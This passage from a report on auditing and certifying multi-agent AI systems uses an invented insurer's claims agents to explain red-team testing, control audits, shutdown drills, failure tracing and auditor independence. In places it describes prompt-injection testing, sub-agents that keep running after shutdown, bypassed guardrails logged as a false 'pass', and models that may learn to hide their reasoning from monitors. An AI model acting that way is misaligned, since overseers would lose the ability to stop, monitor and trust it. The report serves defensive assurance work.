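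The scenarios should be new to the insurer, because a team tuned on last quarter's attacks may recognise only those. They should also include different kinds of attack. *AutoPI* (2026) measures coverage as the share of techniques in a published list that succeeded at least once. In one comparison, its tool covered more than 90% of the techniques, and no other tool exceeded 65%. Two testing tools could therefore have similar success rates even though one had explored far fewer types of weakness.

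After a fix, testers need to repeat the successful attack many times, since some attacks work only occasionally. If an attack worked one time in ten and the fix did nothing, 28 attempts in a row would all fail slightly more than 5% of the time, so the retest needs at least 29 attempts. Testers should also try new variations, because the fix may block only the version they reported. They should then rerun ordinary claims to check that the team hasn't started rejecting honest customers.

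AIUC-1 already includes part of this. AIUC's *Response to Consultation* reproduces the July 2026 release, which requires a list of attack types, adversarial tests at least every quarter, restricted access to test records, and an owner and deadline for each fix. The adversarial testing requirement doesn't mention the testers' hours or attacks that pass from one agent to another. In the same response, AIUC recommends that financial firms test recovery and interactions between agents, and keep records of retesting.

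For one cell of the invented team's coverage table, a fuller record might look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Result to prevent | Outside content causes money to go to the wrong account |
| Effort | Three testers for 15 working days; 1,900 attempts on 40 new claims |
| Access | A full copy of the system, its prompts and its defences |
| Successes | Two, both on day 12 |
| Fix | The payment service pays only into accounts that the customer has confirmed separately |
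| Retest | 60 repeats of each successful attack and five days of new attempts, with no success |

From this record, an assessor could state that three well-informed testers tried for five days after the fix to redirect a payment and failed. Two successes in 1,900 attempts is a rate of about 0.1%, but the assessor should not present that as the chance that a real attack will succeed.

### Fixed benchmarks and open-ended testing

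A fixed benchmark runs the same attacks against every system. A buyer can use it to compare suppliers, and the insurer can easily rerun it after changing a prompt. Two assessors using it should also get similar results, which a certification scheme needs for its certificates to be comparable.

But fixed attacks go out of date, and suppliers can train their models to resist them. Results also depend on which systems the attacks were developed against. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on other models, none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. The attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. A strong model could therefore get a perfect score on a benchmark built from weak models' failures without being seriously tested.

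In open-ended testing, people look for any attack that works against a particular system. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* argues that this gives a better idea of how defences will hold up against real adversaries. However, the results depend on who takes part, and a few skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on the competition. *CART* (2026) suggests treating the work as a search for evidence on a limited budget, with every finding traceable and reproducible. This makes each failure easy to check, but it doesn't make success rates comparable between searches.

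Realism also depends on testing the agents together. Microsoft reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 was nearly immune to certain attacks in a simulated marketplace. In the larger network tested in Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026), even advanced models such as GPT-5 struggled, and single malicious messages spread from agent to agent. The models named for the two experiments were not the same, so the results don't show how much of the difference came from the network. Still, the results give an assessor good reason not to rely on the model supplier's own attack tests.

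A standard should require both a fixed benchmark and open-ended testing. A system that fails the benchmark should not receive a certificate, but passing should only qualify it for the open-ended tests. Testers can then add successful attacks from those tests to the next version of the benchmark. Once the insurer has seen these attacks, resisting them again shows only that the fixes still work, so the testers will need new scenarios.

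## Auditing controls and records in operation

Fault and attack tests show how a system behaves during testing. A certificate also has to hold for the months between tests, when a handler may approve payments without reading them or an engineer may edit a prompt without telling anyone. IT auditors have long dealt with such problems in ordinary software. Most of their methods also work for agents, but the methods of repeating work and checking a sample need to change.

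### General controls and how auditors test them

A control is a rule or mechanism that prevents or catches errors. Some controls apply to one task, such as the invented insurer's $2,000 approval rule. Others, which auditors call general controls, protect the whole computer system. They cover access (who can use what), change (who can alter the software) and operations (how staff run, monitor and stop the system).

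Auditors test general controls because other evidence depends on them. An auditor who reads the payment service's code in June learns only that it enforced the limit in June. But if nobody could have changed the code without leaving a record, and the records show no change since January, the auditor can rely on the June reading for all six months.

A control can fail in its design or in its operation. The approval rule would fail in design if handlers saw only the agents' summary of a claim, and in operation if they could see the invoice but approved payments without looking at it. AIUC wants financial firms to show both how they designed a control and whether it worked in the live system. In its hypothetical example of an agent that might make an unauthorised refund, the evidence includes the settings that limit the agent's tools, the records of its tool calls, and a test in which an outsider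 attempts forbidden actions.

Auditors have four usual methods for gathering such evidence.

| Method | What the auditor does | Example from the invented team | Weakness with agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Asks staff how a control works | Asks handlers what they check before they approve a payment | Staff may not know what the agents send each other |
| Observation | Watches the control in use | Sits beside a handler who is working through the approval queue | People take more care when someone is watching |
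| Inspection | Reads records, settings and code | Matches payments to approvals | The log may leave out a handoff |
| Re-performance | Does the work or the check again | Reruns old claims and compares the results | The same claim may end differently |

Inquiry is the weakest method, and auditors don't normally rely on it alone. It is even weaker when they question the agents themselves. If an auditor asks the assessment agent why it paid a claim in March, the model generates a new explanation, which may have little to do with how it made the decision.

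The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* (2026) apply these methods to the alliance's AI Controls Matrix, one control at a time. Many of the steps are inspections. For example, under the control on agents' security boundaries, the auditor verifies that the supplier has defined, documented and approved each agent's role, its permitted actions and the interfaces it can reach.

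### Identities and delegated permissions

In an ordinary access audit, the auditor checks that each account belongs to a current employee who needs its permissions. Agents often have no account of their own. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, warns that people are giving agents their personal passwords, long-lived access keys and much broader access than the task needs. If a handler at the hypothetical insurer gave an agent their password, the log would record the agent's actions as the handler's. A long-lived key is risky because anyone who copies it can use it until someone cancels it.

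The auditor should therefore check that every agent has its own identity. Reid and colleagues recommend identities that distinguish each running copy of an agent and link it to a named person responsible for it. If the invented insurer runs ten copies of the assessment agent at busy times, an entry labelled only "assessment agent" doesn't show which copy ordered a payment.

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Control* (2026) proposes short-lived identities tied to facts a program can verify, such as a signature of the agent's current code and model. The system would recheck them at every critical operation so that staff could isolate an altered agent. The hypothetical insurer could tie each identity to the hash of the agent's prompt, but it would have to trust the supplier's version name for the model.

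Permissions should also narrow each time one agent delegates work to another. When the invented orchestrator requests the details of one policy, the records agent could receive permission to read only that policy for ten minutes. The auditor would inspect the settings, then try to use the permission to read another customer's policy, and try it again after it has expired. Both attempts should fail. To check whether the control worked all year, the auditor would search the log for database queries that went beyond the permission in force at the time.

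Withdrawing a permission needs its own test because it may happen while a task is under way. Reid and colleagues advise that a withdrawal should interrupt the agents, which can't happen if the system checks permissions only when a task begins. An auditor could withdraw the assessment agent's right to order payments halfway through a claim and see whether its next order still goes out.

Standards for short-lived, narrow credentials already exist, including OAuth 2.0 and SPIFFE, and NIST recommends building on them. Guidance specific to agents is less settled. In February 2026, NIST was still asking in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) how a company might identify its agents and what information an identity should carry. Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) appeared on NIST's site in October. For now, a certification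 standard would need its own requirements for agents.

### Prompts, models and tools under change control

To test change control, auditors compare what changed with what someone approved. They start from the changes that the system itself recorded, because a list of approvals omits any change that nobody submitted. For agents, the record has to cover prompts, model versions and tool descriptions as well as program code, because a change to any of these can alter what an agent does.

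The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines suggest asking for samples of prompt templates and for the change approvals behind AI-related releases. They also tell auditors to look for logs tagged with the deployed version. With those tags, an auditor can tell which configuration handled which claim.

Suppose the hypothetical insurer records a hash of each agent's live prompt every hour. Over 180 days, four agents produce 17,280 hashes, and a program can compare all of them with the approved versions in seconds. It finds that the correspondence agent's prompt differed from the approved one for 62 hours in April. An engineer had shortened it on a Friday evening, after complaints about long emails, and restored it on Monday morning, all without a change request, test or approval. At 400 claims a day, the team handled about 1,000 claims in an untested configuration, which is a control failure even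 if every claim ended correctly.

The auditor should also find out who can make such changes. The person who writes a prompt should not also approve it, and no agent should be able to edit its own prompt, tools or permissions.

### Logs that follow a claim across handoffs

In a team of agents, no single agent holds the full history of a task. At the invented insurer, part of a claim's history is in the orchestrator's messages and the rest is in database queries, payment orders and emails. Joining these records requires every log entry to include the claim number, the agent's identity and a reference to the entry that led to it. Reid and colleagues also recommend logging what each agent inferred from a message, so that investigators can find where an agent filled a gap with a guess.

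The auditor can test the log by tracing 40 payments from the insurer's bank statements back through it to the customers' claims, and 40 claims from the customers' uploads forward through it to their payment, refusal or handler. Both samples have to come from outside the log, since a sample drawn from the log can't include anything the log missed. These tests show whether the records are complete, but the auditor has to establish separately whether anyone could have altered them.

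### Shutdown that reaches every agent

Stopping one agent may leave others running. Reid and colleagues describe staff shutting down a supervisor agent while the sub-agents it started keep running unseen. They recommend that a shutdown signal pass from the orchestrator to every agent below it. As a backup, each agent should have a time limit after which it stops by itself, and the platform should cap how many agents can run at once.

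An auditor can seldom judge the emergency stop from past records, because a well-run system may go a year without using it, so the insurer has to hold drills. In one drill on a copy of the invented team, staff stop the orchestrator while 20 claims are in progress. The other three agents make their last tool calls within four seconds. Five minutes later, however, the payment service sends two payments that the assessment agent had queued before the stop. The insurer would have to decide whether a stop should also freeze queued payments, and write the answer into the control.

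### When a repeated run gives a different result

Re-performance works well on ordinary programs. If the auditor adds up the payments on a claim again, the total should match the payment service's figure to the cent, and a single mismatch is a finding. With agents, a different result may not indicate a fault. In *When Agentic Executions Fail*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had the language model DeepSeek-V4-Pro diagnose a set of recorded agent runs twice, at a setting that should remove most randomness. Its first choice changed in 48% of cases, but its overall accuracy changed by no more than a percentage point.

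The auditor therefore has to compare how often each outcome occurs across many claims. This requires the same prompts and model version, the database as it stood at the time, and a test copy of the payment service that sends no money.

Suppose the auditor reruns 300 old claims from the invented team. In live operation, the agents gave up on 27 of them and passed them to a handler. In the rerun, they gave up on 33. Only 15 claims went to a handler both times, so 30 of the 300 ended differently. But the share passed to a handler rose by only two percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from about −2 to +6. This is no clear sign that the system has changed, although a rise of several points can't be ruled out.

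A second rerun helps interpret those 30 differences. If the two reruns also disagree with each other on about 30 claims, the differences are probably ordinary variation. If they disagree on only five, something about the live system was different, such as a model version that nobody recorded. The auditor should also compare the amounts paid and look at each type of claim separately, because a rise in one type can cancel out a fall in another.

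None of this flexibility applies to limits that ordinary code enforces, where one unapproved payment is still a failure.

### Why ordinary samples miss copied flaws

Auditors usually choose a sample size based on who or what performs the control. For an automated control, they may test one case of each kind, because the program will treat other cases of that kind the same way. For a control that people perform, they often test a few dozen cases, because people make scattered mistakes. Agents fit neither pattern. They vary from run to run as people do, so one case is too few. But every copy of an agent has the same prompt and model, so a flaw can affect every claim of a certain kind and no others.

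Suppose the invented assessment agent ignores the second page of any invoice that has one, and 1% of claims have such an invoice. An auditor who checks a random sample of 25 claims would have about a 78% chance (0.99²⁵) of seeing none of these claims and missing the fault. Meanwhile, the team would get about four claims wrong every day, or more than 700 in six months.

If the sample includes an error, the auditor should find out what triggered it, then search the records for every claim with the same trigger. With human clerks, one error in 25 might suggest an error rate of a few per cent, but the auditor must not treat an agent's error as an isolated exception.

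With electronic records, a program can match every payment above the limit to its approval, so that part of the audit needs no sample. For matters that need human judgement, the auditor can group the claims by invoice format, type of damage and prompt version, and sample each group. Rare formats then appear in the sample even if they make up only 1% of the work. Grouping only helps with triggers that someone has thought of, so a random sample is still worthwhile.

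An auditor could use agents to find relevant records but should leave exact comparisons to an ordinary program. Muth and Margraf (2026), in *Probabilistic Agents in Deterministic Audits*, tested a team of agents on the German government's IT security standard, using a fictional company for which experts had already worked out the answers. The agents were good at extracting the company's systems from documents and finding the parts of the standard that applied. They did worse at working out how much protection each system needed and whether the company met each requirement, which call for definite answers under the standard.

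### Testing the people who approve

A record that a handler approved a payment doesn't show that the handler examined it. Reid and colleagues describe how reviewers come to trust automated output too much, tire of repeated requests and eventually approve by reflex. NIST compares this to attacks in which the victim gets so many login requests that they finally accept one. The auditor can look for warning signs in the records, such as approvals that take four seconds or a handler who hasn't rejected anything for months, though that handler may have had no reason to reject anything.

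A direct test is to plant known errors in the approval queue and count how many the handlers catch. Airports do something similar with software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of real bags. Handlers should know that such tests take place, but not when. Planted cases have to look like real ones and be rare, because a sudden run of obvious errors would put everyone on alert. The payment service must also block any planted case that a handler approves, so that no money goes out.

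Suppose handlers at the hypothetical insurer approve about 40 payments a day. The auditor plants two errors a day for 50 working days, or 100 errors among 2,000 real payments. The auditor then gives the same 100 cases to experienced handlers with no time limit.

| Planted error | Number planted | Caught at normal workload | Caught with no time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payment is higher than the invoice allows | 40 | 38 | 39 |
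| The customer's share of the cost is wrong | 30 | 24 | 29 |
| The insurer has already paid the invoice under another claim | 30 | 12 | 13 |
| Total | 100 | 74 | 81 |

At normal workload, the handlers catch 74%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 65% to 82%. If 1% of real payments in the queue were wrong in the same ways, a wrong payment would get through about once every ten working days.

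The comparison also shows that extra time helps handlers check the customer's share, so the insurer could lower the number of approvals per handler. Extra time hardly helps them spot invoices that the insurer has already paid, because the approval screen doesn't show other claims. That is a flaw in the control's design, and a program that compares invoice numbers would be a better remedy than more careful handlers.

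Reid and colleagues suggest capping each reviewer's workload. When the queue exceeds the cap, the system should slow down, pause less important work or bring in more reviewers. They also suggest reserving some decisions for people. A handler who settles a few claims from scratch each week is more likely to notice when the agents get one wrong.

### Execution records and displayed reasoning

Many language models write out intermediate reasoning before they act, which an auditor might read to learn why an agent paid a claim. The Financial Stability Board's consultation report refers several times to recording this reasoning, but AIUC argues in its reply that firms should not rely on it. The text may not reflect the steps the model actually took, as the Board's own annex also notes, so it can give false assurance. Storing it can also create problems with privacy, security, trade secrets and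 legal privilege.

AIUC would instead have firms keep execution records. These contain inputs and outputs, the documents an agent retrieved, each tool call and its result, the identity and permissions the agent used, the outcome of each automatic check, any human approval or override, and the final consequences. Summaries of the model's reasoning could supplement these records, but only as unverified explanations.

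Reid and colleagues also warn that displayed reasoning can differ from the strategy a model acts on, but they consider it one of the best tools for understanding an agent's decisions and spotting signs that it is pursuing the wrong goal. They argue that the model uses this text to produce its answer, rather than just writing it afterwards as a report, and that it cannot do some tasks unless certain content appears there.

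The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because an audit and an investigation need different evidence. An auditor needs payment orders and approvals, not the model's reasoning, to conclude that the $2,000 limit worked. But suppose the assessment agent in the invented team paid a claim although the invoice and the policy named different people. The execution records would show that the agent had received both names, but only its reasoning might show that it detected the mismatch and paid anyway.

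An agent's written reasoning is also better evidence of a problem than of its absence. If an agent writes that an approval is missing and that it will proceed anyway, investigators should look into it, but pages of sensible reasoning prove very little. A standard should therefore require execution records for every claim and not allow a system to pass on reasoning alone. It could let the insurer keep the reasoning for less time than the execution records and let only investigators read it.

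Displayed reasoning may also become less useful. Reid and colleagues note that training for better performance could push models towards reasoning that people can't read. They advise developers not to train on scores from monitoring this reasoning, because penalising agents for what it reveals could teach them to hide that information.

### Tracing a failure to an agent or a step

Complete records don't guarantee that anyone can find the cause of a failure. Reid and colleagues distinguish three cases: the record has gaps, the record is complete but the decisive step is hard to identify, or no decisive step exists because many reasonable actions combined to cause the harm. Better logs solve the first problem but only help with the second. In the third case, responsibility can only fall on the group of agents as a whole, so the insurer should name in advance the person who answers for the group.

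An early experiment showed how hard the second problem is. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) collected failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. They defined the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling 184 failures and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The best automatic method for finding the responsible agent was right in 53.5% of cases, and the best for finding the decisive step was right in 14.2%.

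The gap between those figures matters when a supplier advertises a diagnostic tool. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that a tool can pick the wrong step and still get credit for the right agent, because each agent acts many times. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found in October that every method it compared was still markedly less accurate on steps than on agents. For the invented insurer, "the assessment agent's reading of the invoice" is a much more useful answer than "the assessment agent".

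One promising approach is to examine how each agent used what it received. In an example from *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026), a program correctly reported two towns, and the next agent misread one of them. A method that only traces where information came from could blame the program. BLADE checks whether the receiving agent used its source faithfully, and so separates new errors from inherited ones. On 1,228 failed runs, it identified the right step 2.2 to 11.1 percentage points more often than a method that read the whole log at once. On three of the sets of runs that Guo and colleagues examined, checking 13% to 23% of the handoffs worked at least as well as checking all of them. An auditor with little time could reasonably start with the handoffs that the final decision depended on most.

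These studies mostly concern agents' mistakes, whereas AgentChaosBench, a benchmark that Zhang, Li and colleagues published in August 2026, covers faults in the system around the agents. The researchers injected ten types of fault into five multi-agent applications. Examples include a failed tool, a message sent to the wrong agent and a bypassed guardrail (a check that should block forbidden requests). This produced 275 traces, 25 of them without a fault. The researchers then asked five language models to name the fault and the component it affected.

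The best model ranked the right type of fault first in 24.8% of faulty runs, compared with about 9% for guessing. It found the right component in 31% and got both right in 22%. Success depended heavily on whether the fault was obvious in the log. Every model ranked a failed tool among its top three guesses in at least 23 of 25 cases, but none ranked a bypassed guardrail there in more than one of 25. A bypassed guardrail's false "pass" looks the same in the log as a real one. Comparing against a normal run of the same task helped the models with some faults, such as oversized responses, but not with bypassed guardrails.

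These scores probably understate what a well-equipped auditor could do. The models had no special training for the task, and the study tried neither the strongest closed models nor a simple program that searches for known patterns, such as the same tool call three times in a row. The guardrail result also suggests rerunning the hypothetical insurer's email scanner on the stored emails and comparing the results with the log. The auditor can do this because the scanner is an ordinary program. Reading the log alone would not reveal that someone had bypassed the scanner and logged a false "pass".

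A standard could also include a test of whether the insurer can trace failures. The assessor would plant a fault, such as a wrong figure, in a copy of the system, then give the insurer's investigators the logs and ask them to find the source of the resulting error. Investigators who can't find a recently planted fault are unlikely to be able to explain a wrong payment made months earlier.

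## Judging the auditor's independence and the reliability of the evidence

An auditor who reproduces the claimed results and reads every log can still reach the wrong conclusion if they have a stake in the result, use tools with the same blind spots as the agents, or rely on altered records. Accountants' codes of ethics judge independence by personal and financial ties, and treat it as something an auditor either has or lacks. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) argues that this approach is too crude for AI agents, partly because auditors now use agents themselves.

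### Three grades for one audit

Ghanem and Al-Bander propose three grades for each audit, from 0 to 3, and take the lowest as the overall grade.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's tools share with the system | Who could have altered the evidence unnoticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The system's own operators, or the agents themselves | The same model family, prompts, tools and hosting | The agent, because the evidence is its own account |
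| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | Tools, guardrails or hosting, but not the model version | The operator or a provider, because they control the logs |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited firm hires and pays | At most a cloud provider | A provider that fabricates a record before anyone signs it |
| 3 | An organisation that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No AI component, and the auditor gets the data by a separate route | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware |

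For grade 2 evidence, the operator signs each record and an outside party holds a fingerprint of the log, so any later change is detectable. At grade 3, secure hardware also certifies which code produced the record.

Suppose the invented insurer's internal auditors recheck the claims team's payments with an agent that runs on the same model as the claims team and reads the insurer's ordinary log. This audit gets 1 for control, 0 for shared components and 1 for evidence, so its overall grade is 0, however careful the auditors are. If the insurer kept signed records and hired an outside firm that used another vendor's model and tools, all three grades would be 2.

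When a supplier won't disclose which components it uses, the grade for shared components can't exceed 1. A person who redoes a check by hand shares no AI components with the agents, so that check gets a 3. The grade doesn't reflect that people and models may still find the same cases difficult. An AI system may gather evidence at any grade, but a named person has to sign the opinion.

### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

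The grade for shared components matters because reviewers with the same weaknesses tend to miss the same faults. Suppose two reviewers each miss a fault with probability *p*. If their misses are independent, both miss it with probability *p*². If their misses have a correlation of ρ, the probability is higher:

chance that both miss = *p*² + ρ*p*(1 − *p*)

If two reviewers each miss a fault with probability *p* = 0.2 and their misses have correlation ρ, then 4% of faults get past both when ρ = 0. When ρ = 0.5, 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 12% get past both, so the second reviewer catches only 40% of the faults the first one misses, instead of 80%. When ρ = 1, the second reviewer catches none of them.

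For a panel of *n* judges, the design-effect correction that applies to repeated runs of one claim gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

effective number of judges = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Nine judges with a pairwise correlation of 0.5 count as only 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8 independent judges. Adding more judges barely helps, because at that correlation no panel, however large, can count as more than two independent judges.

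Ghanem and Al-Bander take their evidence on real panels from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), which tested nine language models from seven families. The models judged how pairs of statements were related, and Kohli compared their answers on 1,000 pairs with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Two similar tests gave 2.35 and 2.48, and a test in which the models chose the better of two answers gave 1.99.

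Agreement between the models was weaker evidence of a correct answer than it appeared. All nine gave the same answer on 319 of the 1,000 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. On the other three tests, the best single model beat the panel. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost to shared errors.

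Using models from different vendors did little to make their errors less similar. The two models with the most similar errors came from Anthropic and Google, and a panel with one model from each family was equivalent to only 1.93 independent models. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

Kohli's models date from 2024 and 2025, and their tasks were classification rather than auditing. Many of the statements were ambiguous, so a "wrong" answer was sometimes a minority view. But even on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel counted as only 2.67 judges. An auditor shouldn't treat agreement between three models as three independent confirmations. For payments at the hypothetical insurer, an ordinary program that recalculates each amount would be a better second check than another model.

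The correlation between pairs of reviewers doesn't determine how well a large panel performs. Ghanem and Al-Bander compare two explanations that fit the same pairwise data, in which each reviewer misses 10% of faults and the correlation is about 0.44. If every reviewer misses certain faults, 4.6% of faults get past all nine members of a panel. If faults only vary in difficulty, just 0.9% do. To tell which explanation is closer to the truth, researchers need to plant faults and measure panels of three or more.

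### A modelled detection rate of 5.9%

Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate how many faults different audits would find. Their best-known estimate is that an internal audit like the one at the invented insurer would find and report 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. The estimate comes from a model whose inputs they chose, and they did not measure any real audits.

The calculation covers faults that the audited agent has already missed. If each agent misses 10% of faults, and 90% of the auditing agent's misses have causes it shares with the audited agent, the auditing agent catches 9.9% of these faults. If an internal team reports only 60% of what it catches, 5.9% of these faults are reported (0.099 × 0.6). With other plausible inputs, the result ranges from 2.0% to 15.7%. The calculation leaves out anything the human auditors find in their own tests, so it doesn't predict how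 a real audit department would perform.

The 5.9% applies to two of the four types of fault in the model. The internal audit finds no faults of the other two types, which include an operator rewriting the log afterwards, because the model assumes that only tamper-evident records can reveal them. This result doesn't depend on the 90% or the 60%.

The model also suggests that changing the technology can matter more than changing the auditor. An outside firm that uses the audited agent's model family finds 8.9% of the type of fault it detects worst, while an internal team with separate technology and the strongest evidence finds 51.6% of the type it detects worst. The internal team's figure falls to 30.6% if a mixed set of models shares more errors than Ghanem and Al-Bander first assumed. The internal team still does better, but the size of its lead depends heavily on numbers that nobody has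 measured.

The model doesn't count false alarms against an audit, so a reviewer that flagged every claim would appear perfect. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want audit reports to give the false-alarm rate beside the detection rate wherever both have been measured.

### Testing the lowest-grade rule

The argument for using the lowest grade is that one serious weakness, such as a bribed auditor or false records, can spoil an audit. If a regulator appoints an auditor who then uses the same model as the agents and believes their account of events, averaging the grades gives the audit a 1 overall, while using the lowest grade gives it a 0.

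Ghanem and Al-Bander tested the rule against several others on all 64 possible combinations of grades. They compared the credit each rule gave an audit with the audit's modelled detection rate for the type of fault it handled worst, after scaling both from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Combinations given too much credit | Combinations given too little credit |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest grade | 26.6% | 23.4% |
| Average of the three | 92.2% | 4.7% |
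| Product of the three | 15.6% | 34.4% |
| Credit only for three 3s | 0% | 35.9% |

Averaging is clearly a bad choice, and a weighted average did almost as badly. The case for using the lowest grade instead of the product is less clear. The product gave too much credit less often and was slightly better at ranking audits (a rank correlation of 0.71 against 0.69). The lowest grade gave too little credit less often, and readers can easily see which weakness it reflects. All these results depend on the model's assumptions, so they can't show which rule would work best on real audits.

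A more serious problem is that a 1 on one scale may not equal a 1 on another. Among audits with an overall grade of 1, the modelled detection rate for the worst type of fault ranges from 0% to 51.6%. Ghanem and Al-Bander provisionally suggest a minimum of 2 on every scale for high-risk systems. In the model, an audit that just meets this minimum detects 45.8% of these faults, while an audit with grades of 1, 3 and 3 detects 51.6% but would fail. A certificate should therefore report all three grades. Before setting minimum grades, a standards body would need results from real audits with planted faults. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe such a study but have not yet run it.

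### Genuine records with missing parts

The evidence grade measures how hard it would be to alter a record unnoticed, but an unaltered record can still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite measurements by Certisyn, a company that monitors 3,413 public web addresses for changes. Certisyn excluded 82 addresses because its tool might have read only part of the content. For 74 of them, the tool stopped reading at exactly 8,388,608 bytes, its limit. A signed fingerprint of such a reading would be genuine, but it would cover only the beginning of the page.

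Ghanem and Al-Bander's remedy is to attach three statements to every record that a conclusion depends on:

- whether the observation finished
- which population the record came from
- what it leaves out, and why

Statements about a record's completeness are separate from its evidence grade because completeness and integrity can vary independently. Someone can tamper with a complete record, and secure hardware can certify an incomplete one. If a record lacks these statements, the auditor may draw conclusions only about what the record covers.

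Suppose the email scanner at the invented insurer keeps a signed log, and the auditor finds 71,400 valid entries for 180 days. The email service's own records show 72,000 messages. The scanner had stopped for a day and a half in June, and 600 emails went out unchecked. Although every signature is valid, the auditor can't conclude from the log that no customer data leaked during those six months. The auditor would have to scan the 600 stored emails or list them as an exclusion.

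Secure hardware has a similar limitation. It can prove that the approved version of the scanner ran, but not that the scanner recognised every piece of customer data.

### Rules on advice and payment

A grade of 2 for control shows that an outside firm did the audit, but not what else the firm sells to the client. ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that certify AI management systems, has detailed rules on this. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from India's accreditation body, reproduces them alongside the general rules for management-system certifiers:

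- A certifier may not advise its clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, or recommend specific solutions.
- It may not carry out a client's internal audits, even under another name.
- Staff who have advised a client should normally wait at least two years before they take part in its certification.
- It may not outsource audits to other organisations, although it can contract individual experts.

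These rules still let the client choose and pay its certifier. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes stricter financial rules for audits of companies that build the most capable AI models. Two of its authors work for AIUC. The paper recommends that payment never depend on the result, that lead auditors own no shares in the company, and that no single client provide a large part of an audit firm's income. Other fields often set that limit at 10% or 15% of annual fees. For the most demanding audits, the paper recommends that someone other than the audited company pay.

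The two sets of rules conflict on subcontracting. Brundage and colleagues expect a lead auditor to hire specialist organisations and take responsibility for the whole result, while ISO/IEC 42006 forbids outsourcing. A standard for multi-agent systems would probably have to allow subcontracting, since few firms can both audit a company's approvals and run thousands of simulated attacks. The specialists would then have to follow the same rules on advice and payment as the lead auditor.

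According to Ghanem and Al-Bander, ISO/IEC 42006 doesn't cover shared components or tampering with evidence. Certifiers can also use AI tools in their own work. A 2025 bulletin from UKAS, Britain's accreditation body, *The use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) technologies in accredited conformity assessment*, gives them principles for doing so but adds no new requirements. A multi-agent standard should at least require certifiers to disclose the models behind their tools.

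### AIUC's combined roles

AIUC launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million from investors and a plan to offer insurance, audits and certification for AI agents (Fortune, 2025). It writes the AIUC-1 standard, accredits the auditors, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance for certified agents. Zack Korman, a security researcher, argues that this combination creates a conflict of interest at every step. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* compares the arrangement to credit ratings, where companies paid the agencies that rated them, which contributed to inflated ratings before the 2008 financial crisis.

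AIUC's founders reply that their insurance business gives them a reason to be strict, because AIUC would directly bear losses on certified agents. This is reasonable, and an ordinary certifier has no such incentive. An insurer also learns from claims which failures cost the most, and could use that knowledge to improve the tests.

The strength of the incentive depends on who pays for the losses. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* reports AIUC's statement that its policies cover up to $50 million and are backed by other insurers. According to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026), a licensed partner pays the claims, while AIUC earns commission, part of which may depend on how low the losses are. Mindgard sells security tests for AI, so it has an interest in this market. If Mindgard's account is right, AIUC would lose money on bad certificates and could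 lose the partner's support, but it would not bear most of the losses.

The incentive also works only for losses that a policy covers. If a certified agent has no AIUC insurance, or harms people in ways that the policy excludes, AIUC loses little except reputation. AIUC also earns revenue from new certificates immediately, while large claims may take years to appear.

AIUC's help with preparation may also weaken its independence. Schellman, which audits against AIUC-1, says the AIUC team works with the client on an initial gap assessment and then helps address the gaps. Under ISO/IEC 42006, a certifier may check whether a client is ready but may not help it fix what is missing. That standard doesn't apply to AIUC-1 certificates, but anyone who has helped design a control will probably find it harder to fail the client for it later.

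The outside auditors provide some protection. They now include the standards body BSI, which audits companies' operational controls for AIUC-1. Sensiba, which has provisional accreditation, says auditors must review production code, configuration and logs. But the vendor chooses its auditor from firms that AIUC has approved.

AIUC would probably get a 2 for control on Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, the same as a certifier with no insurance business, because the scale covers who controls and pays the auditor but not what else the auditor sells. A standard would need separate rules for that, and could require different organisations to write the requirements, accredit the auditors and issue the certificates. Insurers could still use the results to set their prices. An insurer that bore most of the losses would have a better reason to want a strict audit, and could hire and pay the auditor itself.

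### How much the auditor can see

An independent auditor with little access can still miss a great deal. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance and describe what an audit at each level could miss. Their cost estimates are very rough.

| Level | Typical length | Access | What the audit could miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to the system, some internal documents, key staff | Differences between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
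| 2, moderate | Months or more | Some model internals, samples of logs, staff in several departments | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years | All models, and authority to examine anything | Deception that also compromises the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
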